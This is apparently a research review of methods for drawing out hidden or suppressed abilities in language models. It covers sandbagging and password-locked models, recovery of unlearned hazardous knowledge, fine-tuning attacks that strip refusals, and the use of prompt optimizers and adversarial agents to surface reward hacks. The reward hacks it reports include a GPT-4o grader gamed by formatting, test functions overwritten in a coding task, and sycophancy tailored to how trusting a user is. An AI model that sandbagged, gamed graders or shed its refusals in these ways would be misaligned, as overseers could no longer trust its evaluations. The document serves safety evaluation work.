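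Some of the training gains are overstated. The blue team kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself, which favours lucky results. On a noughts-and-crosses test, training raised most models to nearly 100% because the opponent always made the same replies and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Training therefore taught these models the answer rather than revealing a skill.

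The blue team did better in the practice round, which used cruder models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other through prompting, and accused no honest model. Taylor and colleagues had made these sandbaggers from examples in which a model followed an instruction to underperform, which left more obvious traces than imitating a weaker model. How well prompting works evidently depends a lot on the method used to hide the ability.

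Fine-tuning Cedar on one test usually restored its performance on the others. Training on other tasks did not help with Oak, whose lock covered only one type of task. An evaluator fine-tuning a model like Oak therefore needs a correct solution to the dangerous task itself. Training the models not to refuse requests had no effect on either sandbagger.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Such a model might also adapt to resist elicitation, but it might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, whereas Cedar and Oak could underperform without reasoning about it. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that training their models to give excellent answers when the password was present may have made those answers unusually salient, and so easier to elicit. An ability that had not been trained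 in this way could take many more examples to elicit.

### Supplying the start of an answer

A tester can sometimes override a model's tendency to underperform by writing the first words of its answer, such as a phrase that commits it to stating the correct option, and letting the model continue. This changes only the input, but the interface must let the tester write part of the model's turn.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with fine-tuning and with putting five worked examples in the prompt. In the main experiment, the model sandbagged because a prompt told it to underperform. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The researchers fine-tuned on four examples from MMLU, not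 WMDP, so the training could hardly have taught the model the hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Start | Answer begun | Five examples | Fine-tuned | Recovered shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.75 | 28.25 | 19.92 | 58.60 | 10%, −14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.50 | 17.00 | 22.42 | 57.85 | 6%, 18% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.75 | 33.25 | 48.33 | 57.30 | −181%, −5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.25 | 60.75 | 63.83 | 54.80 | 124%, 137% |

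(The Llama model was fine-tuned with LoRA and the others with all their weights.)

Prompts recovered little or nothing on three of the models and beat fine-tuning on the fourth, Qwen3-32B, partly because of poor training runs. With four training examples, the fine-tuned score had a standard deviation of 14.5 points between runs. With sixteen, it averaged 64.05 and varied by less than a point. Against that score, the shares that prompts recovered fall to 90% and 99%, so prompts did about as well as fine-tuning on this model but no better.

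Niyigaba and colleagues do not explain why the models differ so much. An evaluator who had tested these methods only on Qwen would have trusted them far too much. The setup is also an odd test of prompting, because someone who controls the whole input could delete the instruction to underperform.

A score far below chance should make an evaluator suspicious, even without any elicitation. Random guessing on four-option questions gives about 25%, but the table shows that Llama scored 14.50%. Unless many of its answers were unreadable, it must have recognised correct options and avoided them. On a school science test, worked examples lowered Mistral's score from 16.5% to 6.4%.

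The study also included versions of Mistral with underperformance trained into their weights, which Hofstätter and colleagues had built for *The Elicitation Game*. A password-locked version of the base model scored 57.0% when the answer was begun for it and 57.8% when it was given five examples, but only 28.2% after full fine-tuning and 39.2% after LoRA. Niyigaba and colleagues do not report the locked model's starting score, so the recovered share cannot be calculated.

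This result is probably compatible with what Greenblatt and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples to restore performance on multiple-choice questions, the type used here. Four examples were enough for models that underperformed because of an instruction, but apparently too few for models whose weights had been changed to make them underperform.

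Hofstätter and colleagues also made a tougher lock, called circuit-breaking, which changes both the model's answers and its internal activity when the password is absent. On the base model with this lock, prompting by beginning the answer gave 60.8%, while prompting with five examples gave 26.8%. On the version trained to follow instructions, neither prompting method got above 28.1%, and the best standard training method reached 34.0%.

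Niyigaba and colleagues focused mainly on a white-box method that switches off some of a Transformer's attention heads, the units in each layer that compute attention in parallel. They switched off the heads whose activity became least coordinated with that of related heads during sandbagging. In the experiment with instructions to underperform, this alone raised Mistral-24B's WMDP score from 24.75 to 45.50. Because the method involved no training, the model must already have had the knowledge, even though beginning the answer had added only 3.5 points.

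### Searching for unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The experimenter knows that the model once had the knowledge but, unlike with a password lock, doesn't know whether any prompt can still retrieve it.

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five used text prompts: two used gradients to choose tokens, one used the model's own token probabilities, one had another language model write the prompts, and one used a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its internal vectors, deleting some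 of its weights or fine-tuning it.

Each search had to find one prompt that helped across all the questions, so the prompt could not simply contain the answers. The table gives the accuracy of each method's best version on the biology part of WMDP. Versions were judged by how much hazardous knowledge they lost and how much general ability they kept. The original model scored 0.70.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best input search | Best tampering | Recovered share |
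|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting (RR) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 5% |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 30% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 26% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 22% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 3% |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 3% |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 5% |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 13% |

Five prompt searches found almost nothing in the model treated with RR, the method with the best balance. An evaluator with only black-box access would have concluded that the model had forgotten its hazardous biology knowledge, but someone with the weights could have restored nearly all of it. TAR was the only method that resisted tampering, but both TAR and gradient difference left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

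The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt search on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then tried a private prompt search that most of the research team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models, and the private search did better on the other five. On the original model, input search did slightly better than tampering.

The 64 out of 65 result is weaker evidence than it sounds. All the models descend from one original, and most come in groups of eight that differ only in how long the unlearning had run. The prompt searches were also related. Their success rates across the models had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so when one search did poorly on a model, the others usually did too. Five failed searches are therefore much weaker evidence than five unrelated failures would be.

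The searches were also fairly weak. The two that used gradients ran for only 10 to 50 rounds, although each round tested hundreds of candidates. The language model that wrote prompts was small, had no instruction training, and received only the overall accuracy of each attempt. Che and colleagues did not try an optimizer like GEPA, which learns from failures on individual questions. They also count tuning the input vectors as tampering, whereas by the definitions used here it is close to using a soft prompt. The recovered shares in the table therefore apply only to these particular text-prompt searches.

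There is direct evidence that better prompts exist for RMU. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites earlier work in which people recovered hazardous knowledge from RMU models with handwritten prompts, even though RMU had resisted many automated attacks. These studies provide no comparable evidence for RR. The knowledge is clearly still in the RR model's weights, but there may be no reasonable prompt that can reach it. If so, the prompt searches accurately measured what a user could extract through the input, but not what someone with access to the weights could do.

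### Does fine-tuning teach the facts again?

Che and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers. If those papers contained the answers, the training might have taught the models hazardous biology from scratch. The high scores after tampering would then be evidence only that a model can learn, and the recovered shares would be too low.

Some of their own results count against this. One attack took a single training step on 64 short extracts from biology papers that were not hazardous. It raised the score on hazardous biology by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on harmless text can hardly teach that much. (The paper describes all its fine-tuning attacks as taking 16 steps or fewer, but its list of settings includes some with up to 50.)

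Deeb and Roger designed a test that answers the objection more thoroughly. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After a model had unlearned all of them, they retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of a treaty doesn't help with the year of an unrelated election, so the retraining could not teach the model the test answers. If its score on the remaining facts rose, the model must still have contained them.

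They define removal strictly. Suppose $Y$ is the correct answer to a question, and $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after a perfect unlearning would look no different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a substitute:

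$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. In every case where the model had kept its other abilities, retraining brought its accuracy back to at least 88% of the original model's, so most of the information was still there. This recovery rate slightly overstates the effect of retraining because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions and the retrained one 62%, the rate would be 89%, but the retrained model would have regained only 82% of the original's lead over guessing.

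The results were different for facts that the researchers had added themselves. They invented names and birth years, fine-tuned a model on them, and then made it unlearn them. Retraining still recovered most of the facts unlearned with RMU, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Since guessing alone would give at least 25%, there was little sign that any of the information survived. The researchers also retrained a model that had never been trained on the invented birth years, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, which confirmed that the facts were independent.

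Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make what it adds easier to remove. They advise researchers to test unlearning on knowledge from pretraining, since invented facts can make a method look better than it is. Password locks also come from a short period of fine-tuning, so they may be easier to remove than a lock that developed during the model's main training.

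Low accuracy after retraining does not prove that the information is gone. If a model hid each fact in a separate way, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model forget certain people's birth years while remembering those of others. Unlearning cut accuracy on the forgotten years to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%, so their test recovered the hidden information in at least this case. However, the test works only for separate facts. Many dangerous capabilities are more like the ability to write code, which nobody can divide into independent pieces to test whether training on some reveals the rest.

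The objection largely fails for factual knowledge, though. Small amounts of fine-tuning mostly revealed knowledge that unlearned models still contained, so the prompt searches by Che and colleagues had missed it.

### Safeguards under heavier tampering

Most released models have not been through unlearning. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, which hides an ability without trying to remove it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such refusals survive nine attacks in 21 models with downloadable weights, including five with extra protection against tampering. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, and the ninth tuned vectors in its internal representations without changing the weights.

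Each answer to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack scored above 0.74 without lowering general knowledge by more than a tenth. Among ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. A smaller set of tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results.

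When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit on lost knowledge and looked only for the most harmful-sounding answers, full fine-tuning cut one model's score on a general knowledge test from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to everything but may be of little practical help. Evaluators who remove refusals by training should check that the model can still do the tasks being tested.

The benchmark does not include text-prompt search, so it cannot be used to calculate a recovered share. The closest comparison is the attack that tuned vectors, which resembles a soft prompt. On the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, it raised harmfulness much less than the harmful fine-tuning attacks did. This fits the weaker results of soft prompts in mathematics, although the attack aimed to remove refusals rather than improve a skill.

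Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different training settings for each combination of model and attack, and their results show why a single run is not enough. They tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack, in which training lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the examples were harmful. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. An evaluator who tested only the weak attack would have judged the model safe to release, but the score under the full-strength attack was at least 0.82.

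## Using prompt optimization to find reward hacking

In the experiments on hidden abilities, the researchers knew what a search was supposed to find, but a company that trains a model with RL doesn't. The model learns whatever earns a high score, so if the scoring has a flaw, it may learn to exploit that flaw instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large RL run, cites research in which models that learned reward hacks in coding tasks later misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. Companies therefore want to find the flaws before training, or at least to know which ones a model has learned to exploit.

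*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) proposes looking for reward hacks with a prompt optimizer. Before RL or alongside it, a tester optimizes a prompt against the same reward and then reads the prompt. The optimizer, GEPA, can improve the score only by rewriting instructions, so any exploit it learns should appear in the prompt in plain English, whereas RL stores the same exploit in the weights, where nobody can read it.

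The usual way to catch reward hacking is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But some models don't write any, and those that do can leave out decisions they can make in one step, such as whether to agree with a user. Each piece of reasoning also covers only one task, so a reader can miss an exploit that the model uses only on rare inputs. An optimized prompt applies to every task, and people can edit it.

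### Three environments with flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with deliberate flaws and optimized each reward with both GEPA and RL. In Hinted MMLU, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise. In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas, and the model sees notes from their earlier conversations. The reward favours confirming the beliefs of users who follow AI advice uncritically and correcting the beliefs of users who check it.

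In the last environment, Word Chain, the model has to link words through common phrases, as in rock, roll, dice ("rock and roll", "roll the dice"), and then criticise its own chain. Another language model grades the answer and can see the criticism. If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject it, so the model gets more reward by insisting that every link is good.

Biddulph and Carroll checked whether each GEPA prompt described the exploit and whether the RL-trained models mentioned it in their written reasoning, comparing prompts and models that led to similar rates of hacking. In all three environments, most of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently.

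This comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose environments in which a model can hack without reasoning about it. In coding tasks, hacking usually takes some planning, which tends to show up in the reasoning. Optimized prompts would probably have a smaller advantage there.

### What the sycophancy prompt contained

One of GEPA's prompts for Targeted Sycophancy explicitly instructs the model to maximize its reward by imitating an "Expert" whose stance depends entirely on how trusting the user is. The model must first look through the notes and classify the user as either a skeptic, who consults doctors or lawyers, cross-checks facts and follows regulations, or a believer, who acts on advice without review.

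The prompt then gives the model opposite instructions for skeptics and believers. The model should tell a skeptic that there is no scientific evidence for the suspicion, attribute it to stress or fatigue, and recommend therapy. It should tell a believer that the suspicion is true, cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics, and recommend encryption or shielding. In the prompt's example, a user fears that the tiles at home are tracking them. The model tells the skeptic that the brain tends to see patterns in noise, and tells the believer that industrial surveillance is well documented and that they are not paranoid.

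The rest of the prompt is mostly about style, calling for heavy use of bold type, no section headings, a deeply serious tone and a greeting by name. Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic method that removes the parts of a prompt that do not contribute to the reward. It cut nearly all of the style rules but kept the classification of users and the two opposite responses, so these were almost certainly what earned the reward.

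GEPA's prompts also reflected an intended part of the reward. For skeptical users, the reward function required the answer to suggest talking to a human, and the prompts often told the model to send these users to mental health professionals. A tester could therefore use such prompts to check what behavior a reward encourages, both intended and unintended.

### Deleting the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete only the instructions to hack from each prompt. The score under the flawed reward generally fell, the score on the intended task rose, and the model hacked less often. Deleting the classification and the instructions for believers from the sycophancy prompt leaves a model that tells everyone there is no scientific evidence and suggests therapy.

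This is evidence that the deleted words had caused much of the hacking. If they had only described something the model did anyway, deleting them would have changed little. A tester in an ordinary environment can repeat only part of this check. Biddulph and Carroll could measure performance on the intended task because they had planted the flaws and knew what a good answer was. A tester who doesn't know where the flaw is has only the flawed score, which would also fall if they deleted honest, useful advice. They would need a separate automated grader or a person to judge the answers.

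Deleting the main description of the exploit sometimes did not fully stop the hacking. Some prompts still contained example answers that showed the hack. In Hinted MMLU, some hints took the form of a fake grading script, and describing the model as a logic engine for working with such scripts made it copy their answers more often. In the sycophancy environment, an instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. None of these phrases tells the model to cheat. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could probably spot them by looking for odd instructions, since each run produces only one prompt.

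### Where prompts fell short of reinforcement learning

In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL. This fits the longer comparisons of GEPA and RL described earlier. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words. GEPA also makes a few large changes while RL makes many small ones, and a better optimizer might close part of the gap.

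A tester who only wants to find exploits doesn't need a prompt that matches RL's score, because a prompt can describe an exploit perfectly even if the prompted model carries it out less reliably than a trained model would. But the scores alone don't show whether the gap comes from this lower reliability or from something RL learned that no prompt mentioned, possibly another exploit.

Giving GEPA example answers from a model already trained with RL on the same task narrowed the gap. This helped even when the examples left out the model's reasoning, so the method might work on models whose reasoning is missing or unreadable. However, someone has to run the RL first, so the method can help explain what a trained model has learned but can't give a company warning before training starts.

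### Exploits that a reader would miss

An exploit may never appear in the prompt if the model already uses it. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, which asked the model to judge its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often wrote no criticism even before optimization, so GEPA did not need to add an instruction to leave it out. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the problem by asking the model for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They suggest that measuring what a real environment encourages may require a model that does not already hack.

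This is a serious limitation because most current models have had a lot of RL and may bring habits from it. A tester should read a sample of the model's answers under the starting prompt before optimizing. If the model already exploits the grader, a clean prompt at the end of the search is very weak evidence against reward hacking.

Other exploits can be easy to write down and hard to recognise. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a model whose score rose during RL on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, although it had not become any better at them. Only 6.7% of the answers that the grader marked correct contained the right answer. The model had found a layout, with headings, bullet points, bold type and sections labelled as key context, that made the grader, GPT-4o, accept wrong answers. (The behaviour never returned after the researchers replaced the grader.)

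A prompt optimizer could easily have written down that layout, and a reader would probably have taken it for a harmless style rule. GEPA's sycophancy prompt similarly demanded bold type, which turned out not to matter. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to delete the rule, see whether the score drops, and then check some answers against a source other than the grader.

How readable the prompts are also depends on the optimizer. Biddulph and Carroll never saw GEPA write a completely unintelligible prompt, but methods that use gradients to choose tokens can produce strings that look random. Biddulph and Carroll propose using RL to train better prompt writers, and Singhal and colleagues' results with a trained writer suggest that this would raise scores. But if the reward depends only on the prompted model's score, the training does nothing to keep prompts readable, so it could weaken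 the method's main advantage.

### A coding exploit that reinforcement learning found

A coding environment built around a small model, Qwen3-4B, would make a good test for prompt search, because RL quickly finds the environment's exploit and the untrained model almost never uses it. *Steering RL Training*, which studies ways to prevent reward hacking, describes the environment. The model writes Python solutions to programming problems. To grade a solution, the environment calls a function that contains the tests, and a flaw lets the model replace this function with its own version. The task mentions the function's name but doesn't say that the model can replace it.

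Before training, the model exploited this flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. During GRPO training, it began hacking after about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed. After 200 steps, it hacked on 79% of the test problems. On another 14%, it gave a correct solution but replaced the tests anyway. A model trained the same way without the flaw hardly ever hacked, so the flawed reward caused the behaviour.

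No published experiment appears to have run a prompt optimizer in this environment, so we can only estimate whether one would have found the exploit. Each RL step used 256 attempts, so at a rate of 0.09% the exploit would appear about once every four steps, or 18 times in the first 80 steps, before counting any increase from training. At the same rate, a GEPA search as long as those on the six benchmarks described earlier would produce the exploit two to six times, and the search would show only some of these cases to the model that rewrites the prompts. In some of them, the solution would also be correct, so replacing the tests would earn no extra reward.

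However, GEPA doesn't need to see an exploit to propose it. The rewriting model is usually much stronger than the model doing the task, and it sees the name of the test function in each question. It might guess that the function can be replaced, especially if the records it sees include the test output. Once a prompt described the exploit, the search would probably keep it. The untrained model solves about 20% of the training problems, so it would solve every problem in a batch of three less than 1% of the time. With a prompt that explained the exploit, it could routinely pass all three. The gap between good and bad prompts would therefore be far larger than on the AIME problems.

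The researchers did look for handwritten instructions that made the untrained model hack more, some of which explained the flaw. They used these for inoculation prompting, in which the tester gives the model permission to hack during RL and removes it afterwards, in the hope that the model then behaves normally. The increase in hacking suggests that prompts alone can draw out the exploit, but the researchers already knew what the exploit was, and discovering one is harder.

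GEPA can also fail when it starts from a defective prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), such a search lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 23.81% to 13.50%. A different optimizer, which tests several explanations for the failures and sometimes restarts at random, reached 87.57% from the same prompt. A single GEPA run that finds no exploit is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

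### Prompt optimizers that game their graders

Prompt optimizers sometimes change a task to make it easier to pass, even when nobody has asked them to look for flaws. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) measured this on 148 requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum number of sentences. They selected requests that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. Their optimizer, also called PrefPO, has a language model compare the outputs of two prompts, then rewrites the losing prompt. They compared it with TextGrad, which repeatedly revises a prompt using written criticism.

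A separate language model judged whether each optimized prompt gamed the criteria instead of serving the request. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's, or 31% when PrefPO was instructed to make only small changes. The judge also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimized requests, so the absolute rates are probably too high, and no person checked its verdicts. Still, the difference between the two optimizers is too large to come from a judge that flags prompts at random.

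The examples are rather mild. One prompt replaced "at least 50" sentences with "exactly 65", and others lowered a 300-word limit to 200 or banned words that the request allowed. An answer of 65 sentences contains at least 50, so the grader is right to pass it. These prompts add a safety margin and make the answers more rigid than the user wanted. They show that an optimizer will distort a request to raise the score, but they are weaker evidence that it would find a real flaw in a grader, such as the replaceable test function.

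The same tendency can make prompt search overstate a dangerous capability. If the winning prompt exploits a flaw in the grader, it may score higher than the model could without the exploit. Retesting the prompt on new questions corrects for luck but not for the exploit, which works on those questions too.

### Telling agents to look for exploits

A tester can also search for flaws more directly by telling an agent to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 1,968 command-line tasks. The prompt told the agents to pass the automatic checks without doing the task, and the agents could not see the checking code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. The agent searches for flaws as it works from a single instruction, so this method does not optimize the prompt.

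A language model judged which successes were hacks. Zhong and colleagues inspected the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. This check is useful because *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a result in which a language model recognised malicious code changes with only 55.4% accuracy. The audit in that paper confirms exploits by running them.

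*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks, so the two results probably come from the same audit.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how much an attacker's information matters. On 102 tasks, they asked three models to cheat with no help, with a list of publicly known exploits, or with access to the checking code. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model exploited at least once.

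| Model | No help | Known exploits | Checking code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3 | 46.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

A tester who used only Gemini 3.1 Pro with no help would have judged nearly two-thirds of the tasks secure, yet the same model could exploit almost all of them after reading the checking code. Zeng and colleagues then had weaker models repeatedly attack and repair the tasks. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5 exploited 17.6% of the tasks with no help, but still exploited 71.6% when it had the checking code.

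In Zhong and colleagues' study, one task that rewards fast programs shows how a large search can miss an exploit when agents can't see the checking code. The score is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the agent's program. On two occasions, agents that could read the checking code thought of slowing down the reference program, and one reported a speedup of more than 93,000 times. No agent did this in 49 attempts without the code, although the trick doesn't require seeing it. Even if agents had a 5% chance of finding the trick on each attempt, they would miss it in all 49 about 8% of the time.

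Developers already use this kind of search before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes an agent that probed coding environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. The developers gave it examples of earlier hacks, and it found many hacks that they had not seen in training. They kept fixing the weaknesses and rerunning the agent until it found no more.

During the final RL run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. This is encouraging, but the agent explains only part of the low rate, because the developers also blocked network access, trained the model on corrected examples of its own hacking, and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero. Each step used about 25,000 attempts, so a 2% rate would still mean about 500 hacks per step, not counting any that the auditors missed.

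The developers of Avalon-M1 audited their environments before training, but report that "the real test came during training", when increasingly capable agents were trying to maximize the reward. Over the run, they made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environments. Some of these environments exposed the correct solution in the project's version history, and others contained broken tasks, so not every fix closed an exploit. Even so, needing this many fixes suggests that a search before training can miss many problems that RL later reveals.

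### Existence, discovery and frequency

A company preparing an environment for RL wants to know whether an exploit exists, whether RL would find it, and how often the trained model would use it. Prompt search is most useful for showing that an exploit exists. If an optimized prompt describes one, the tester can repair the grader and run the same prompt again. If the score collapses, the exploit was real. But a search that finds nothing can't show that the environment is safe.

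Whether RL would find the exploit depends on how often the model stumbles on it and how much it pays compared with the model's other attempts. In the Qwen3-4B study, a monitor caught 90% of hacks in one run and cut their reward to 0.5, the same as for a wrong answer. The other 10% still earned 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

This is more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer, so RL continued to reinforce hacking, and the hacking rate was high at the end of the run. A prompt search can measure how much an exploit increases reward by comparing scores with and without the instruction. It doesn't measure how easily the untrained model would find the exploit by chance, because the optimizer may have supplied an exploit the model would never have produced.

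RL can also fail to learn an exploit that exists. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports seven failed attempts to use GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model to exploit flawed rewards in a word-guessing game. At first, exploiting the flaws raised the reward by only about 0.03 or 0.04. A later version increased the advantage to about 1.2, and the model began to exploit it during training but had stopped by the end. Larger models may behave differently, but a prompt optimizer that reported this exploit would have raised a false alarm about what RL would teach, though the flaw would still have been worth fixing.

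A prompt gives almost no guidance on how often a trained model would use an exploit. A model that follows a plain instruction to cheat may do so on nearly every task, whereas the rate after RL depends on details of the training. In the Qwen3-4B environment, a version of the task with more detailed wording led to a hacking rate of about 21% instead of 79%, although the researchers ran that version only once. Studying this dependence requires training runs. Prime Intellect, an AI company, does this by rewarding an arbitrary word such as "silver" and varying the training conditions to see what makes the habit of using it stronger or weaker.

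Measuring how often prompt search and RL find the same exploits could show how well prompt search predicts what RL would learn. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes such a test possible by adding exploits that a program can detect to existing tasks. Researchers could run a prompt optimizer and RL separately on many of these tasks and count the exploits that only one of them found. Biddulph and Carroll's three environments are a small version of this, but each had a single planted flaw that was easy to describe in words.

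## Prompting and fine-tuning in real dangerous-capability evaluations

When researchers plant flaws in a model or deliberately hide its abilities, they can check a search against a known answer. A company deciding whether to release a model has no such answer, and published tests that apply both prompting and weight training to hazardous tasks are rare. Two studies from 2025 come closest, and although neither reports all three scores needed to calculate a recovered share, both indicate where the gains came from. In biology, training an OpenAI model helped mainly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web. On a set of hacking puzzles, having a model rewrite its own prompts helped more than a small fine-tuning run.

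### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had reinforcement-learning expertise, good data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

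The researchers first removed the model's refusals with an extra stage of RL that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks. Developers call such a version helpful-only. The researchers then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They gave the biology version a web browser and trained it on existing question sets and on laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors.

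The most striking change came on long-form questions about how someone might create a biological threat. The released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the trained version scored higher than experts, who score about 20%. The trained version also improved on many other biology tests, but it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built training data for that weakness.

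Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing the model's refusals and to the browser. Changing only the model's inputs might have achieved much of both. Any scaffold can supply a browser, although here training also aimed to improve how the model used it. Jailbreaks, prompts that get round refusals, might have replaced the anti-refusal training. They used jailbreaks and repeated sampling on rival models that refused the same questions, but report no such test on gpt-oss, so nobody knows how much of the gain prompts would have recovered.

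When a model can use a browser, its answer may come from the web rather than from the model, as with the French-English dictionary. The researchers blocked some sites to stop the model from looking up test answers. But attackers can browse too, so the score with a browser is more relevant to risk.

Other ways of using more computation did not help in biology. Taking the most popular answer from several copies of the model brought no improvement on the two multiple-choice tests where the researchers tried it. They also checked whether gpt-oss was weak because OpenAI had removed or reduced the biological material in its pretraining data. A similar model, o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way, did about equally well on biology after the same anti-refusal training.

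### Why training added so little in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds a hidden string by breaking into a program or decoding a file. Its score rose slightly on harder, professional-level challenges that were not in its training data, but the increase could have been due to chance. In five simulated networks, o3 and all the versions scored zero unless they received hints.

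Training away refusals and giving the model a browser had both helped in biology, but neither helped here. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. After training, the model did not try the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up early and guessed, which had little to do with hacking. METR would class some of these failures as spurious, meaning that a better prompt or scaffold might fix them. Wallace and colleagues tried a scaffold that proposed several next actions at each step and had the model choose the best, as well as supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points.

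However, they report no prompt search and describe their scaffold as basic, noting that scaffolds in which one agent delegates work to others have done better elsewhere. The low cybersecurity scores are good evidence that more RL of the kind already used on the model would not bring quick gains, but weaker evidence about what a serious search over prompts and scaffolds would find.

Persistence alone could also raise the score. To estimate how far, Wallace and colleagues adjusted the usual formula for at least one success in $k$ tries:

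$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on one try, and $\alpha$ accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, 100 tries would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. They estimated from their data that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries when searching a copy of some open-source code, but probably not on a live system without being noticed.

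### How OpenAI judged the result

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with it. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after fine-tuning.

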